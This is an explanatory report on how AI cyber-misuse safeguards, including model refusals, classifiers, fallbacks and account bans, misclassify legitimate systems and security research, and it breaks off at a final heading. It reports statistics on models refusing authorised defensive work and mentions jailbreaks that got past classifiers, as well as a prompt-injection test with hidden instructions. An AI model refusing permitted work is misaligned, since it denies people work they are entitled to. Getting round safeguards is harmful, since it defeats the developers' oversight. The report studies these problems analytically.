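# How refusal policies misclassify unusual but legitimate security and systems research

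## What are AI misuse safeguards, and what counts as a mistake?

AI misuse safeguards are measures AI companies use to try to keep their models from helping people do harm. In computer security, companies train their models to refuse certain requests, run separate programs that block suspicious ones, limit who can use the strongest features, and review accounts afterwards. These measures sometimes also stop lawful work, especially when it looks like an attack. A programmer writing a driver for a new network card and a criminal writing a rootkit (a program that hides malicious software) both produce code that runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Both may ask an AI model how to intercept a call to the kernel or load code at start-up, and their requests can look alike when they are only a few lines long.

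### What low-level engineers share with attackers

Low-level engineering is work close to the hardware or the operating system. Its most familiar products are drivers, which let the operating system and a device communicate. Microsoft's *What is a driver?* also includes software drivers, which aren't tied to a device and which programmers write to access operating-system data that ordinary programs can't. An ordinary program runs in "user mode" with its own private memory, and if it crashes, the rest of the machine keeps running. According to Microsoft, all code in "kernel mode" shares one address space, so a faulty driver can overwrite the data of other drivers or the operating system.

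Rootkit authors want that same reach. Rootkits intercept and modify the calls through which the operating system supplies information about itself, so that a malicious file or network connection no longer shows up, according to the *Rootkit* entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit* (Dorner and Klausner, 2024) points out that attackers often package rootkits as drivers because operating systems let drivers run with the kernel's own privileges.

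Legitimate and malicious work also overlap below the kernel. Firmware is the software on a device's own chips, and some of it runs before the operating system starts. Engineers replace it to fix faults or support new hardware. An attacker who infects it keeps access even after a complete reinstallation of the operating system. A hypervisor runs virtual machines, so it sits between the hardware and the operating systems inside them. Cloud computing depends on hypervisors, but some rootkits also start up as hypervisors and secretly run the victim's system on top. Both the lawful and the malicious versions load first and control everything that loads later.

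A debugger can pause another running program, read its memory and change its code. Attackers also read memory to steal passwords, and some rootkits overwrite the memory of a harmless process and run under its name. A packer compresses or encrypts a program, which then unpacks itself in memory when it starts. Software companies pack their products to hinder copying, and malware authors do it so that scanners will not recognise their programs. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code. People do it to keep old equipment running, find flaws, steal designs and study malware. Those who study malware need to know what attackers know. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, warns that analysing a malicious driver takes specific knowledge of Windows that can be difficult to acquire. Defenders may therefore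 ask an AI model the same questions about the kernel as programmers and attackers do.

Dorner and Klausner tested how well technical features alone can separate lawful software from rootkits. They listed seven properties that researchers commonly attribute to rootkits, including evading detection, starting early in the boot process, sending information off the machine and resisting removal. They then scored four anti-cheat systems, which players install so that online games can check for cheating. Each system got one point per property and counted as "rootkit-like" if it reached four points. Two did: FACEIT Anti-Cheat and Riot Games' Vanguard. The researchers chose the cut-off themselves, and the count depends on it. Their definition of a rootkit includes *unauthorised* access, but none of the seven properties measures authorisation. Much of the difference between an anti-cheat driver and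 a rootkit lies in who agreed to install it, which the code does not show.

Security people call a technique dual use if it is useful for both defence and attack. In *Navigating Dual-Use* (2024), the AI security company Irregular put debugging and code analysis in this class. It argued that any policy for refusing dual-use requests will stop some legitimate users and let some malicious ones through.

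### Four things that users call a refusal

A user who does not get the expected answer tends to say that the AI refused. At least four different things may have happened.

Strictly speaking, a refusal is when the model itself declines a request, because its developer trained it to. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually do this. They write a detailed policy, then train the model on examples that people and other models produce from that policy. OpenAI, the maker of the GPT models, says it trains its models to refuse requests for help stealing credentials.

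A misuse classifier is a separate system from the model it monitors. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the company's Claude Fable 5 model, describes its classifiers as smaller automated AI systems that watch an interaction and block the model from responding when a request or an output looks harmful. A classifier may therefore block a response even when the model would have helped. The trigger can also be something the user didn't type. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists files, web search results and stored memory among the things its checks read, so if a user gives the model a log file full of an intruder's commands, the checks read those commands too.

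Even developers can confuse a classifier block with a refusal by the model. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) distinguish the two in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide for Anthropic's customers, but add that the customer's software receives both under the same label, "refusal". A second field can name the classifier responsible. A company that logs only the label will count the two together in its statistics.

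A fallback sends the blocked request to a weaker model instead. Anthropic's own apps do this automatically unless the user turns it off. The app notifies the user and keeps the conversation on the weaker model until the user switches back. Developers who use the API must set up the fallback themselves, or they get only the refusal. In OpenAI's milder variant, an extra automated check delays the answer, and the user may choose to retry with a faster, less capable model. The classifier makes the same judgement in a fallback as in an outright block, so a wrong judgement is the same error in both. It does less harm in a fallback because the user still gets an answer, perhaps a good one.

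Account restrictions affect more than a single request. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes how, on some models, users can temporarily lose access if their suspicious activity passes a set threshold, and mentions a seven-day period and a way to appeal. If a customer has not given each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation. A series of requests that look risky can also lead to extra checks on everything an account sends, including questions unrelated to security. Anthropic also issues warnings, bans accounts and puts organisations on hold. These measures are based on judgements about a pattern of behaviour or a person, so one mistake can block many harmless requests.

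Anthropic's ban figures show how hard such mistakes are to count. From January to June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or roughly one for every ten appeals. Nobody has confirmed that the unappealed bans were correct, so the share of bans overturned, under 0.4%, is not the share that were mistaken. The figures also cover every kind of violation, most of which may have nothing to do with cybersecurity.

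### Counting mistakes

Misuse classifiers commonly score each request. The company picks a threshold, and the system blocks whatever scores above it. A false positive is a harmless request that the system treats as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful request that it lets through. Lowering the threshold makes the same classifier miss fewer harmful requests but block more harmless ones.

*SoK* (2023), a review of research on intrusion detection in industrial systems, gives the standard formulas for three ratios that describe a classifier's results. In these formulas, TP is the number of harmful requests the classifier flags, FN is the number of harmful requests it misses, FP is the number of harmless requests it flags, and TN is the number of harmless requests it lets pass.

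- Recall, the share of harmful requests that it catches, is TP / (TP + FN).
- The false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that it flags, is FP / (FP + TN).
- Precision, the share of its alarms that are right, is TP / (TP + FP).

A classifier can have a low false-positive rate and still have low precision. In an invented example, 1,000 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It therefore flags 950 harmful requests and 19,980 harmless ones, so only about 4.5% of the requests it flags are harmful.

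| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,930 | 979,070 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier passes 98% of harmless requests, but only 950 of its 20,930 alarms are correct, a precision of about 4.5%. Catching all 1,000 harmful requests would raise precision only to 4.8%. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.095%, a factor of about 21.

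Harmful requests are rare, so even a small fraction of the harmless ones outnumbers them. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about systems that watch networks for break-ins, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in their performance. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 leading security papers and found that researchers still ignored this problem in a tenth of them. They give the example of a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. If there are 100 harmless events for every attack, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones.

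A classifier with low precision can still be a good one. If a missed attack would do enough harm, a company may reasonably accept twenty false alarms for each correct one. The right threshold depends on how much harm missed attacks and false alarms do.

An average can also hide a much higher error rate for one group. Suppose, in the invented example, that 1% of the harmless requests come from people doing low-level engineering, such as driver development, and that the classifier flags half of them. That makes 4,995 false positives from 9,990 requests. The false positive rate for everyone else is then about 1.5%, and the overall rate is still 2%. A company that monitors only the overall rate would not notice that half of this group's harmless requests are blocked.

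### A mistake by whose rule?

Someone has to sort requests into harmful and harmless before any of these ratios can be calculated. For dual-use work, that sorting depends on a policy, which may itself rule out lawful work.

Anthropic has published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block. It lists debugging as benign, so blocking a programmer who wants help with a driver that crashes at start-up goes against the policy. It lists exploit development, which means writing code that uses a software flaw to do something the system should not allow, as "high-risk dual use". Anthropic acknowledges that activities in this category are part of security professionals' daily work, but expects to block them until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. A blocked request for an exploit is therefore consistent with the policy even when it comes from a penetration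 tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems and report the weak points, and whose work may be entirely lawful.

A more accurate classifier would help the programmer, who was blocked by a classifier error, but not the tester, who was blocked by deliberate over-blocking. It might well block the tester more reliably. Anthropic's "safety margin", its practice of deliberately blocking some probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through, makes this distinction less clear, because a blocked debugging request may fall inside that margin and so also be deliberate.

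Packing is a harder case because Anthropic lists it as a prohibited use, under the evasion of defences, with no stated exception for a company that packs its own product to prevent copying. Whether blocking that company would be a mistake depends on how Anthropic interprets its rule, which outsiders cannot know.

Whether a model's response counts as a mistake can depend on the policy used to judge it. Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at Irregular, sent three leading models two requests for identical actions on a cloud account, with different opening lines. All three models refused one version and complied with the other. One of the two responses must be wrong under a policy that judges only the technical content of a request, which the researchers favour, but both could be right under a policy that gives weight to users' stated purpose.

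The same ambiguity affects any published error rate. Blocking the penetration tester's exploit counts as correct if the company labels its test requests by its own policy, but as a false positive if it labels them by whether the work was lawful. A company can therefore accurately report few false positives while a security team accurately reports constant blocking.

The message a blocked user receives rarely shows whether the block was a mistake. In *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's documentation for developers, a refusal can carry a category such as "cyber" and a short explanation, but neither field distinguishes a request the policy forbids from one the classifier misclassified. Users can report a block that seems incorrect, and Anthropic uses these reports to narrow its safeguards. People whose defensive work is repeatedly blocked can apply to its Cyber Verification Program for looser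 safeguards. The programmer with the crashing driver should report the block and the penetration tester should apply to the program, but each has to guess which kind of block it was.

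## What are today's AI cyber safeguards meant to block?

Users can only judge whether a block was a mistake if they know what the company meant to block. In July 2026 Anthropic published a detailed list of what Claude Fable 5's safeguards are meant to block. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small group of partners for defensive work. On 30 June, three weeks after launching both models, Anthropic rated Mythos 5 above every other model, and above all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5's safeguards are meant to keep that ability out of general use while leaving its other abilities available to everyone.

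### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic trains its misuse classifiers to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories, from clearly dangerous to clearly harmless. The table gives the examples closest to systems work.

| Category | Intended treatment | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Block all | Developing rootkits, bootkits and hardware implants; obfuscation; packing; log tampering; command-and-control servers |
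| High-risk dual use | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts | Exploit development; privilege escalation; virtual-machine and container escapes; penetration testing; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find |
| Low-risk dual use | Allow many, but block a large fraction | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find; testing cryptographic protocols for research |
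| Benign | Allow; any block is probably a false positive | Debugging; secure coding; fixing known flaws; log analysis; malware reverse engineering |

A bootkit is a rootkit that loads before the operating system. Obfuscation means rewriting code to make it harder for people and scanners to read. Privilege escalation means gaining more rights on a machine than an account should have. In a virtual-machine escape, code running inside a virtual machine breaks out into the host computer.

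Anthropic prohibits a technique when it offers attackers far more than it offers defenders. Some prohibited techniques are plainly criminal, such as ransomware and the sabotage of power or water systems. Anthropic also blocks others that it acknowledges defenders regularly use, including ways of evading detection, because they are common in real attacks and can do great harm. A request for a prohibited technique is therefore still prohibited when its purpose is lawful.

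According to Anthropic, lawful and harmful cases of high-risk dual use differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A classifier that reads only a conversation can't verify either. The target matters as well as the technique, so Anthropic puts security assessments of industrial controllers, core telephone networks and payment systems in the high-risk category.

Anthropic treats the search for vulnerabilities, or flaws that an attacker could use, as low-risk if other models or tools could find the same flaw and high-risk if they could not. Its reasoning starts from the security community's long-held view that reporting a flaw helps the people who can repair it more than it helps attackers. Attackers can still build exploits from a public report or a patch, so Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits. It also tries to block the search for very complex flaws that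 usually only top experts find, because a jailbreak (prompting that gets past a model's safeguards) could otherwise give attackers something that no other model offers.

Under this rule, the boundary moves as other tools improve. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks uses the same relative measure, which the company illustrates with Log4Shell, a serious flaw made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell at that time would rate as serious, assuming no other tool could find it. It would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

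The rule is awkward for people who study unusual systems because nobody can be sure before a search whether another model would find the same flaws. An obscure device may have simple flaws that any model would notice, but original work on difficult targets tends to find flaws that other models miss. Research is therefore more likely to count as high-risk when it adds more to what existing tools can do.

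### Where ordinary engineering crosses the lines

Anthropic's list includes rootkits, bootkits and hardware implants, but not their lawful counterparts, such as drivers, boot loaders and firmware. An engineer has to infer that writing a driver counts as ordinary coding. That is surely right for most drivers, but less clear for tasks that use a technique on the list.

Packing a product to hinder copying and obfuscating its licence check are two of these. Some high-risk and prohibited entries also describe things that harmless software does all the time. "Persistence", the security term for staying on a machine after a restart, is high-risk, yet background services and many drivers have to start with the machine. Command-and-control servers are prohibited, but a company that remotely manages thousands of its own devices also needs a server to send them commands and collect the results.

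One job can fall into two categories. Suppose a hypervisor developer gets a report that programs can escape from a virtual machine. Debugging is benign, and so is fixing a known vulnerability. But to check the fix, the developer will probably want a small program that triggers the escape, and writing that program looks like high-risk exploit development.

Similarly, reverse engineering malware is listed as benign, but Anthropic prohibits developing, modifying, or "debugging" it. "Debugging" here probably means getting faulty malware to work, but analysts use the same word for running a sample under a debugger to see what it does. They also sometimes have to modify a sample before it will run in a laboratory. An honest description of their work therefore contains terms from both the benign and the prohibited lists.

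Anthropic also excludes some activities from these classifiers, including game modding and cheating. A game cheat may read and change another program's memory, as some malware does. Programs that use the same technique can therefore fall under different rules because their purposes differ.

### How the safety margin works

A clearer policy would not settle all of these cases, because Anthropic leaves a safety margin by setting its classifiers to block some requests that the policy allows.

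As a hypothetical example, suppose each request has a true danger level from 0 to 100, and the policy is to block everything at 50 or above. The classifier can only estimate the level, and may be wrong by up to 15 points. If it blocks at an estimated 50, a request with a true level of 60 can score 45 and get through. If the company lowers the threshold to 35, the classifier blocks every request with a true level of 50 or more, but it also blocks many requests below 50, some of which may have a true level as low as 20.

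Jailbreaks are a reason to lower the threshold further. Suppose clever wording can take another 10 points off a score. A request with a true level of 50 might then score only 25, and the company would have to lower the threshold to 25 to be sure of catching it. At that setting, the classifier could block a harmless request with a true level of 10.

| Threshold | What the company can be sure of blocking | Lowest true level that the classifier might block |
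|---|---|---|
| 50 | Requests at 65 or above, without a jailbreak | 35 |
| 35 | Requests at 50 or above, without a jailbreak | 20 |
| 25 | Requests at 50 or above, even with a jailbreak | 10 |

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks. Blocking a wide margin of probably harmless requests limits what most jailbreaks can achieve, because a minor one unlocks only requests within that margin. A more serious jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a "universal" one unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, it classified every jailbreak reported until then as minor.

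Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected the extra false positives to frustrate users, but said it accepted them to make the model's other capabilities widely available. The practical alternative was a restricted release like Mythos 5's. On this reasoning, blocking more of security researchers' requests allows people in other fields, such as biology and accounting, to use a better model.

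Anthropic tightened the safeguards again in June 2026, before US export controls on the model ended. Amazon researchers had found a way past the classifiers and got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in more than 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In Anthropic's own tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and the company described the work as routine defence. The new classifier therefore blocked little that attackers could not get elsewhere, so Anthropic has to justify it as a safety margin that keeps attackers well away from dangerous requests.

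The margin affects some users more than others. It covers much of the low-risk category and part of the benign one, and only requests that look very clearly safe avoid it. A question about a spreadsheet formula usually does, but a question about why a driver's hook crashes the kernel may not, because a rootkit author could ask it in the same words.

### What changed after July

Claude Opus 5, also from July 2026, has the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that Anthropic allows it to search source code for vulnerabilities at every level of access. Anthropic still blocks it from searching compiled binaries, the form in which programs usually reach their users, because attackers make more use of that kind of search.

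The new rule is easier to apply than the old one because a user can see whether there is source code, but can't know whether another model would have found a flaw. The rule is only a rough guide to intent. A company has the source code of its own products and an outsider usually doesn't, so the rule favours the people who can fix the flaw. But anyone, including an attacker, can read the source code of Linux, and defenders often have only binaries, such as a hospital with old equipment or a manufacturer that buys firmware from a supplier. The rule blocks most research on firmware and closed drivers, even when there is a good reason for it.

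In September 2026 Anthropic also loosened the rules for the Fable line. Fable 5.1 is allowed to find vulnerabilities, but Anthropic still redirects requests for penetration testing, exploit generation and binary scanning to a weaker model.

Claude Opus 5.5 came out the same month. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, its cyber safeguards enforce the same policy as those of Opus 5, but with a temporarily wider safety margin while the company works on the classifiers' false-positive rate. In the invented example, the policy line stays at 50 and the threshold drops. Two models with the same written rules can therefore treat the same borderline request differently. Anthropic attributed the wider margin to the model's capabilities. Opus 5.5 equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation the company reported, although Anthropic saw no sign that it could develop new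 kinds of attack.

Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5 as an agent that carries out tasks with tools, without the additional safeguards it uses in production. In this test, the model helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and it refused malicious requests least often. The model's own training therefore blocks relatively little, so Anthropic relies more on the other layers. A systems researcher who is blocked while using Opus 5.5 has probably triggered a classifier.

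The classifiers have spread to more models. Constantin (2026) reported in late September, in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5*, that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the first model in Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet line to have cyber safeguards. It also beat Anthropic's flagship on a test of agentic coding, which may explain why the company no longer reserved these limits for its largest models. Engineers who had never used those larger models could now encounter the classifiers.

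In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced another pair of models built on one underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity safeguards and is open to anyone. Organisations doing beneficial security work can apply to use Mythos 5.2.

### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI ties its safeguards to a rating of each model's abilities. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for managing severe risks, a model has "High" cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. It might do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

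The first model that OpenAI treated as High was GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the decision as a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable. The model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on three tests: professional-level hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications, and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI considered good results on all three necessary for a High rating but not sufficient. The puzzles follow prepared attack paths, for example, and the simulated network had no defenders to notice an intruder.

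A small change in ability can therefore bring a large change in safeguards. GPT-5.3-Codex matched its predecessor on the puzzles and scored 90% on the web flaws, up from 87%. The predecessor was not consistent enough to be rated High, so it did not have the safeguards that come with that rating. A programmer who switched to the newer model would have faced stricter checks for the same requests. OpenAI has since rated GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, the next level up.

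OpenAI calls its protection for High models a "layered safety stack". It trains the models to refuse some requests and uses automated monitors to look for signs of suspicious cyber activity. For most customers who use the models through the API, the interface for software developers, suspicious activity above a threshold leads to a temporary suspension. Before suspending an individual user, OpenAI gives warnings and has staff review the case. As a milder measure, it delays some users' answers or offers them a weaker model.

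OpenAI adds checks on individual requests for customers with "zero data retention", whose data it does not store, presumably because it has no records to review later. A check can interrupt a reply that has already begun.

OpenAI's thresholds are less likely than Anthropic's classifiers to affect a legitimate user who asks one unusual question, but more likely to affect someone who works on such problems all day. Anthropic may block a driver programmer's first question about intercepting kernel calls. OpenAI might answer that question and many like it, then suspend the account because of the overall pattern. OpenAI says it is still calibrating the system and may occasionally flag legitimate research or defence, though it expects to affect only a small portion of traffic.

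OpenAI also advises customers who build agents that can take sensitive security actions to add their own check, which compares each proposed action with the approved scope of the job. The customer's system should deny unauthorised actions and hold ambiguous ones for a person to decide. OpenAI gives this advice even to customers it has vetted, because its approval covers access to a model and not the systems the customer may test. A security firm knows from its contract which machines it may attack, so it can determine whether an action is authorised more reliably than a classifier can.

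Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has different safeguards from the API. Systems programmers who use it may also be limited by its sandbox, which has little to do with preventing misuse. The sandbox is a closed environment where the agent's commands run, by default with no network access and permission to change only the current project's files. It protects users from the agent's mistakes and from malicious instructions hidden in outside material. Loading a driver or flashing a device usually requires more access, and users can approve commands that run outside the sandbox on their own machines. A failure in the sandbox therefore reflects its settings, not a judgement about the user's purpose.

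### Cryptography

In July 2026, Anthropic put research tests of cryptographic protocols, such as SSL and TLS, in the low-risk category. SSL and TLS encrypt the traffic between a browser and a website. Anthropic expected to allow many such requests but still block a large fraction of the category as part of the safety margin.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they are further strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to prevent the models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.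 Both had reported the findings to the US government and restricted access to them.

Cryptographers develop new attacks as a normal part of their work. The companies themselves call their own testing best practice, because a cryptographic system earns trust by surviving repeated attempts to break it. An exploit targets a particular program, but a new attack on a cipher may begin as a question in pure mathematics, for instance about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A number theorist might ask the same question with no interest in encryption.

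The day before, Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, had argued against slowing such research. Goldwasser (2026) wrote in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that confidence in a cryptographic system has to come from its ability to withstand scrutiny, not from an absence of attacks. Decades of open research and attempted attacks gave modern cryptography much of its strength. She also doubts that anyone can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few AI companies, so slowing legitimate researchers would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. She would instead have researchers be cautious about disclosure, coordinating with the people affected and allowing time for repairs when they find a weakness in a system already in use.

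Goldwasser's example is the results on lattice-based encryption that Anthropic published on 30 November. They include a quantum attack on certain structured lattices that would need astronomical computing resources to threaten today's systems. The results did not improve known attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes, and they do not affect unstructured lattices. Goldwasser welcomes such findings because designers can use them to choose safer parameters, such as larger keys. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in cryptography, though her argument does not depend on it.

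Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser with approval, but their measures fit only part of her argument. She supports caution about disclosure, which includes restricting access to the findings. Stopping a model from helping with new attacks, however, limits research itself, at least for cryptographers outside the two companies who rely on their models. The best defence of this limit is that even if adversaries will eventually find the same weaknesses, a delay gives organisations time to replace vulnerable systems. The two companies plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027. This defence grows weaker as systems are replaced, and the companies gave no end date for the safeguards.

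The companies also gave no details of what the models will refuse, so the effect on cryptographers is not yet known. Research tests of TLS may or may not stay in the low-risk category. The companies have not explained whether "widely used cryptography" includes teaching examples based on real ciphers, or reduced versions of those ciphers that researchers attack for practice. The phrase could also affect people who test new ciphers of their own by trying to break them. They usually start with methods that worked against older ciphers, and improving those methods could produce a new attack on a cipher already in wide use.

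## How often do they stop legitimate work, and what sets them off?

The most detailed public measurement of how often AI models refuse lawful security work comes from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend working computer systems while professionals attack them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from the competition, each with one request to an AI model and one reply. The researchers work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers. They counted every refusal as a mistake because the event was authorised.

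The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2%, and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, 6.6%.

The researchers then searched the requests for 11 words that attackers often use, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". They also searched for signs that the user had permission, such as the name of the competition or "blue team", the usual term for defenders. The approximate numbers of requests in the last column are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

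| Requests | Refused | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| With an attack-related word | 30.5% | 120 |
| Without one | 11.2% | 2,270 |
| With a sign of authorisation | 21.8% | 120 |
| Without one | 11.6% | 2,270 |
| With both an attack-related word and a sign of authorisation | 50.0% | 10 |

Refusal rates also varied by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a computer's settings more secure), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about looking for vulnerabilities and 18.9% about responding to incidents. They refused none about analysing logs.

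### Single words or overall meaning?

The table suggests that the models react to particular words, but another analysis in the study makes this less clear. Campbell and colleagues computed an embedding of each request, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then trained some programs to predict refusals from the embeddings and others to predict them from simpler facts about the request.

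They scored each program by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen refused request than to a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. The program that used only the embeddings scored 0.827. The one that used attack-related words and signs of authorisation scored 0.572, lower than the 0.623 for the one that used which of the three models had received the request.

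Attack-related words can nearly triple the refusal rate and still predict refusals poorly because they are rare. Only about 36 of the 291 refused requests (12.4%) contained one of the 11 words, compared with about 3.9% of answered requests. For a yes-or-no test, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between these two shares, which gives about 0.54. The AUC is low because most refusals happened without the words, so it doesn't mean that the words have no effect.

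Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models respond to requests based on their similarity to harmful content, not the user's intent. The high score for embeddings fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because an embedding reflects the subject, the phrasing and often some clues about purpose, and the predictor's success doesn't show which of these mattered. The researchers leave open what the models have learned to avoid.

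They also looked at the ten requests most similar to each refused one. The models had refused 32.7% of these neighbours, compared with 12.3% of the neighbours of answered requests. Refusals cluster, but the models still answered about two-thirds of the requests most similar to a refused one. Some of this inconsistency comes from pooling three models with different refusal patterns. Even so, an engineer could not reliably predict a refusal from a list of risky words.

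### How reliable are the competition results?

A program counted refusals by searching replies for set phrases. Some, such as "I can't help", are clear refusals, but the list also includes "potentially malicious" and "could be misused for". The program would therefore count a complete and useful answer about securing a server as a refusal if it mentioned potentially malicious traffic. This may partly explain why system hardening had the highest refusal rate, even though it resembles an attack less than most of the other tasks.

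Three of the researchers checked the program by reading 200 replies. The program had marked 50% of these as refusals and the researchers marked 35%, and the two sets of labels matched on 80% of the replies. The program must therefore have wrongly marked 35 replies as refusals and missed 5 real refusals.

The researchers call their published rates upper bounds for this reason, but the overall rate may be about right. The program marked 12.2% of the full set as refusals, a much smaller share than in the checked sample. If its error rates were the same in both, about 189 of the 291 replies it marked in the full set were real refusals, and it missed about 105 others. The total would be 294, almost the same as the published count, although the estimate of 105 rests on only five missed refusals in the sample. The breakdowns by word and task are less certain, because roughly a third of the replies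 behind them may not have been refusals.

The vocabulary comparison is also observational. Campbell and colleagues describe the requests with and without attack-related words as equivalent in meaning, but the students did not write them in matched pairs. A student who used the word "payload" was probably asking for something different from a student who didn't, and the models may have reacted to that difference.

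In something closer to an experiment, the researchers rewrote requests to remove signs of authorisation, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The drop was only about ten requests. Models can also answer a request on a second try after refusing it on the first, and the paper doesn't report resending the original requests unchanged as a comparison.

The 50% refusal rate for requests with both attack-related words and signs of authorisation is even weaker evidence, because it represents five refusals out of ten. Requests with attack-related words but no sign of authorisation were refused 28.7% of the time, so about three refusals in ten would be expected. The search for authorisation also counted phrases as loose as "our network" and "competition". The study is therefore reasonable evidence that mentioning permission did not help with these models, but poor evidence that a clear statement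 of permission made things worse.

Some of the refusals may also have been correct under the developers' own rules. To train competitors, one student asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. The program would be lawful to use in a competition, but it could also be used for break-ins, and Anthropic's current policy would probably treat it as high-risk dual use.

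All three models date from 2024, and newer ones seem to refuse much less. In September 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on 61 benign and dual-use security requests, such as running network-scanning tools and interpreting the results of a penetration test. It ran each request ten times in its coding agent, Claude Code, and the model helped in 98.4% of the runs. The other 1.6%, about ten runs, could be scattered refusals or one request refused all ten times.

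The improvement has not been steady. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused legitimate ones more often.

Anthropic ran the Mythos 5.1 test without its production classifiers, and the competition study measured refusals by models, not blocks by separate classifiers. So neither result shows how often today's classifiers stop legitimate work.

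### What sets off the classifiers

Anthropic says the cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1 work in two stages. First, a "probe" examines the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags those that seem related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then reviews the flagged conversations, and the system combines both results to decide whether to block. A conversation about security should therefore trigger a second check but not an automatic block.

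The training data may matter more than the vocabulary. Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful exchanges, versions of those exchanges altered to resemble jailbreaks, and attacks from automated testers. It gave more weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse. If the classifiers learned that emphasis, an engineer who spends hours modifying a kernel with an agent may be more likely to trigger them than a student who asks what a rootkit is.

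A small, unsigned test from June 2026, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, fits this idea. It gave the model 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test. The classifiers blocked all 15 high-school biology questions but none of the 15 on computer security. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fifteen questions are too few to rule out a substantial error rate on security questions. If the true rate were 18%, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no blocks. The model also had to reply with only a letter, which is a very different task from writing a driver.

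Classifiers may react to material the user didn't write. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, gave Fable 5.1 tasks in which an attacker had hidden instructions in the content the agent would read. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 23% of all runs and roughly half of the coding runs. The hidden instructions may not have caused every fallback, since the coding tasks themselves could have looked suspicious. Falling back may be sensible when someone is trying to hijack an agent, but the classifiers may react the same way to hostile material that malware analysts give models on purpose.

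Developers have also blamed individual words. it-daily, a German technology news site, passes on reports that low-level work in C, C++ and Rust is especially affected, and that terms such as "hook" and "unsafe" can trigger a block. In Rust, "unsafe" is an ordinary keyword that programmers need for much low-level code. It is unclear from such reports whether the word itself caused the block, because the surrounding code usually looks like systems work too.

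### What the published rates count

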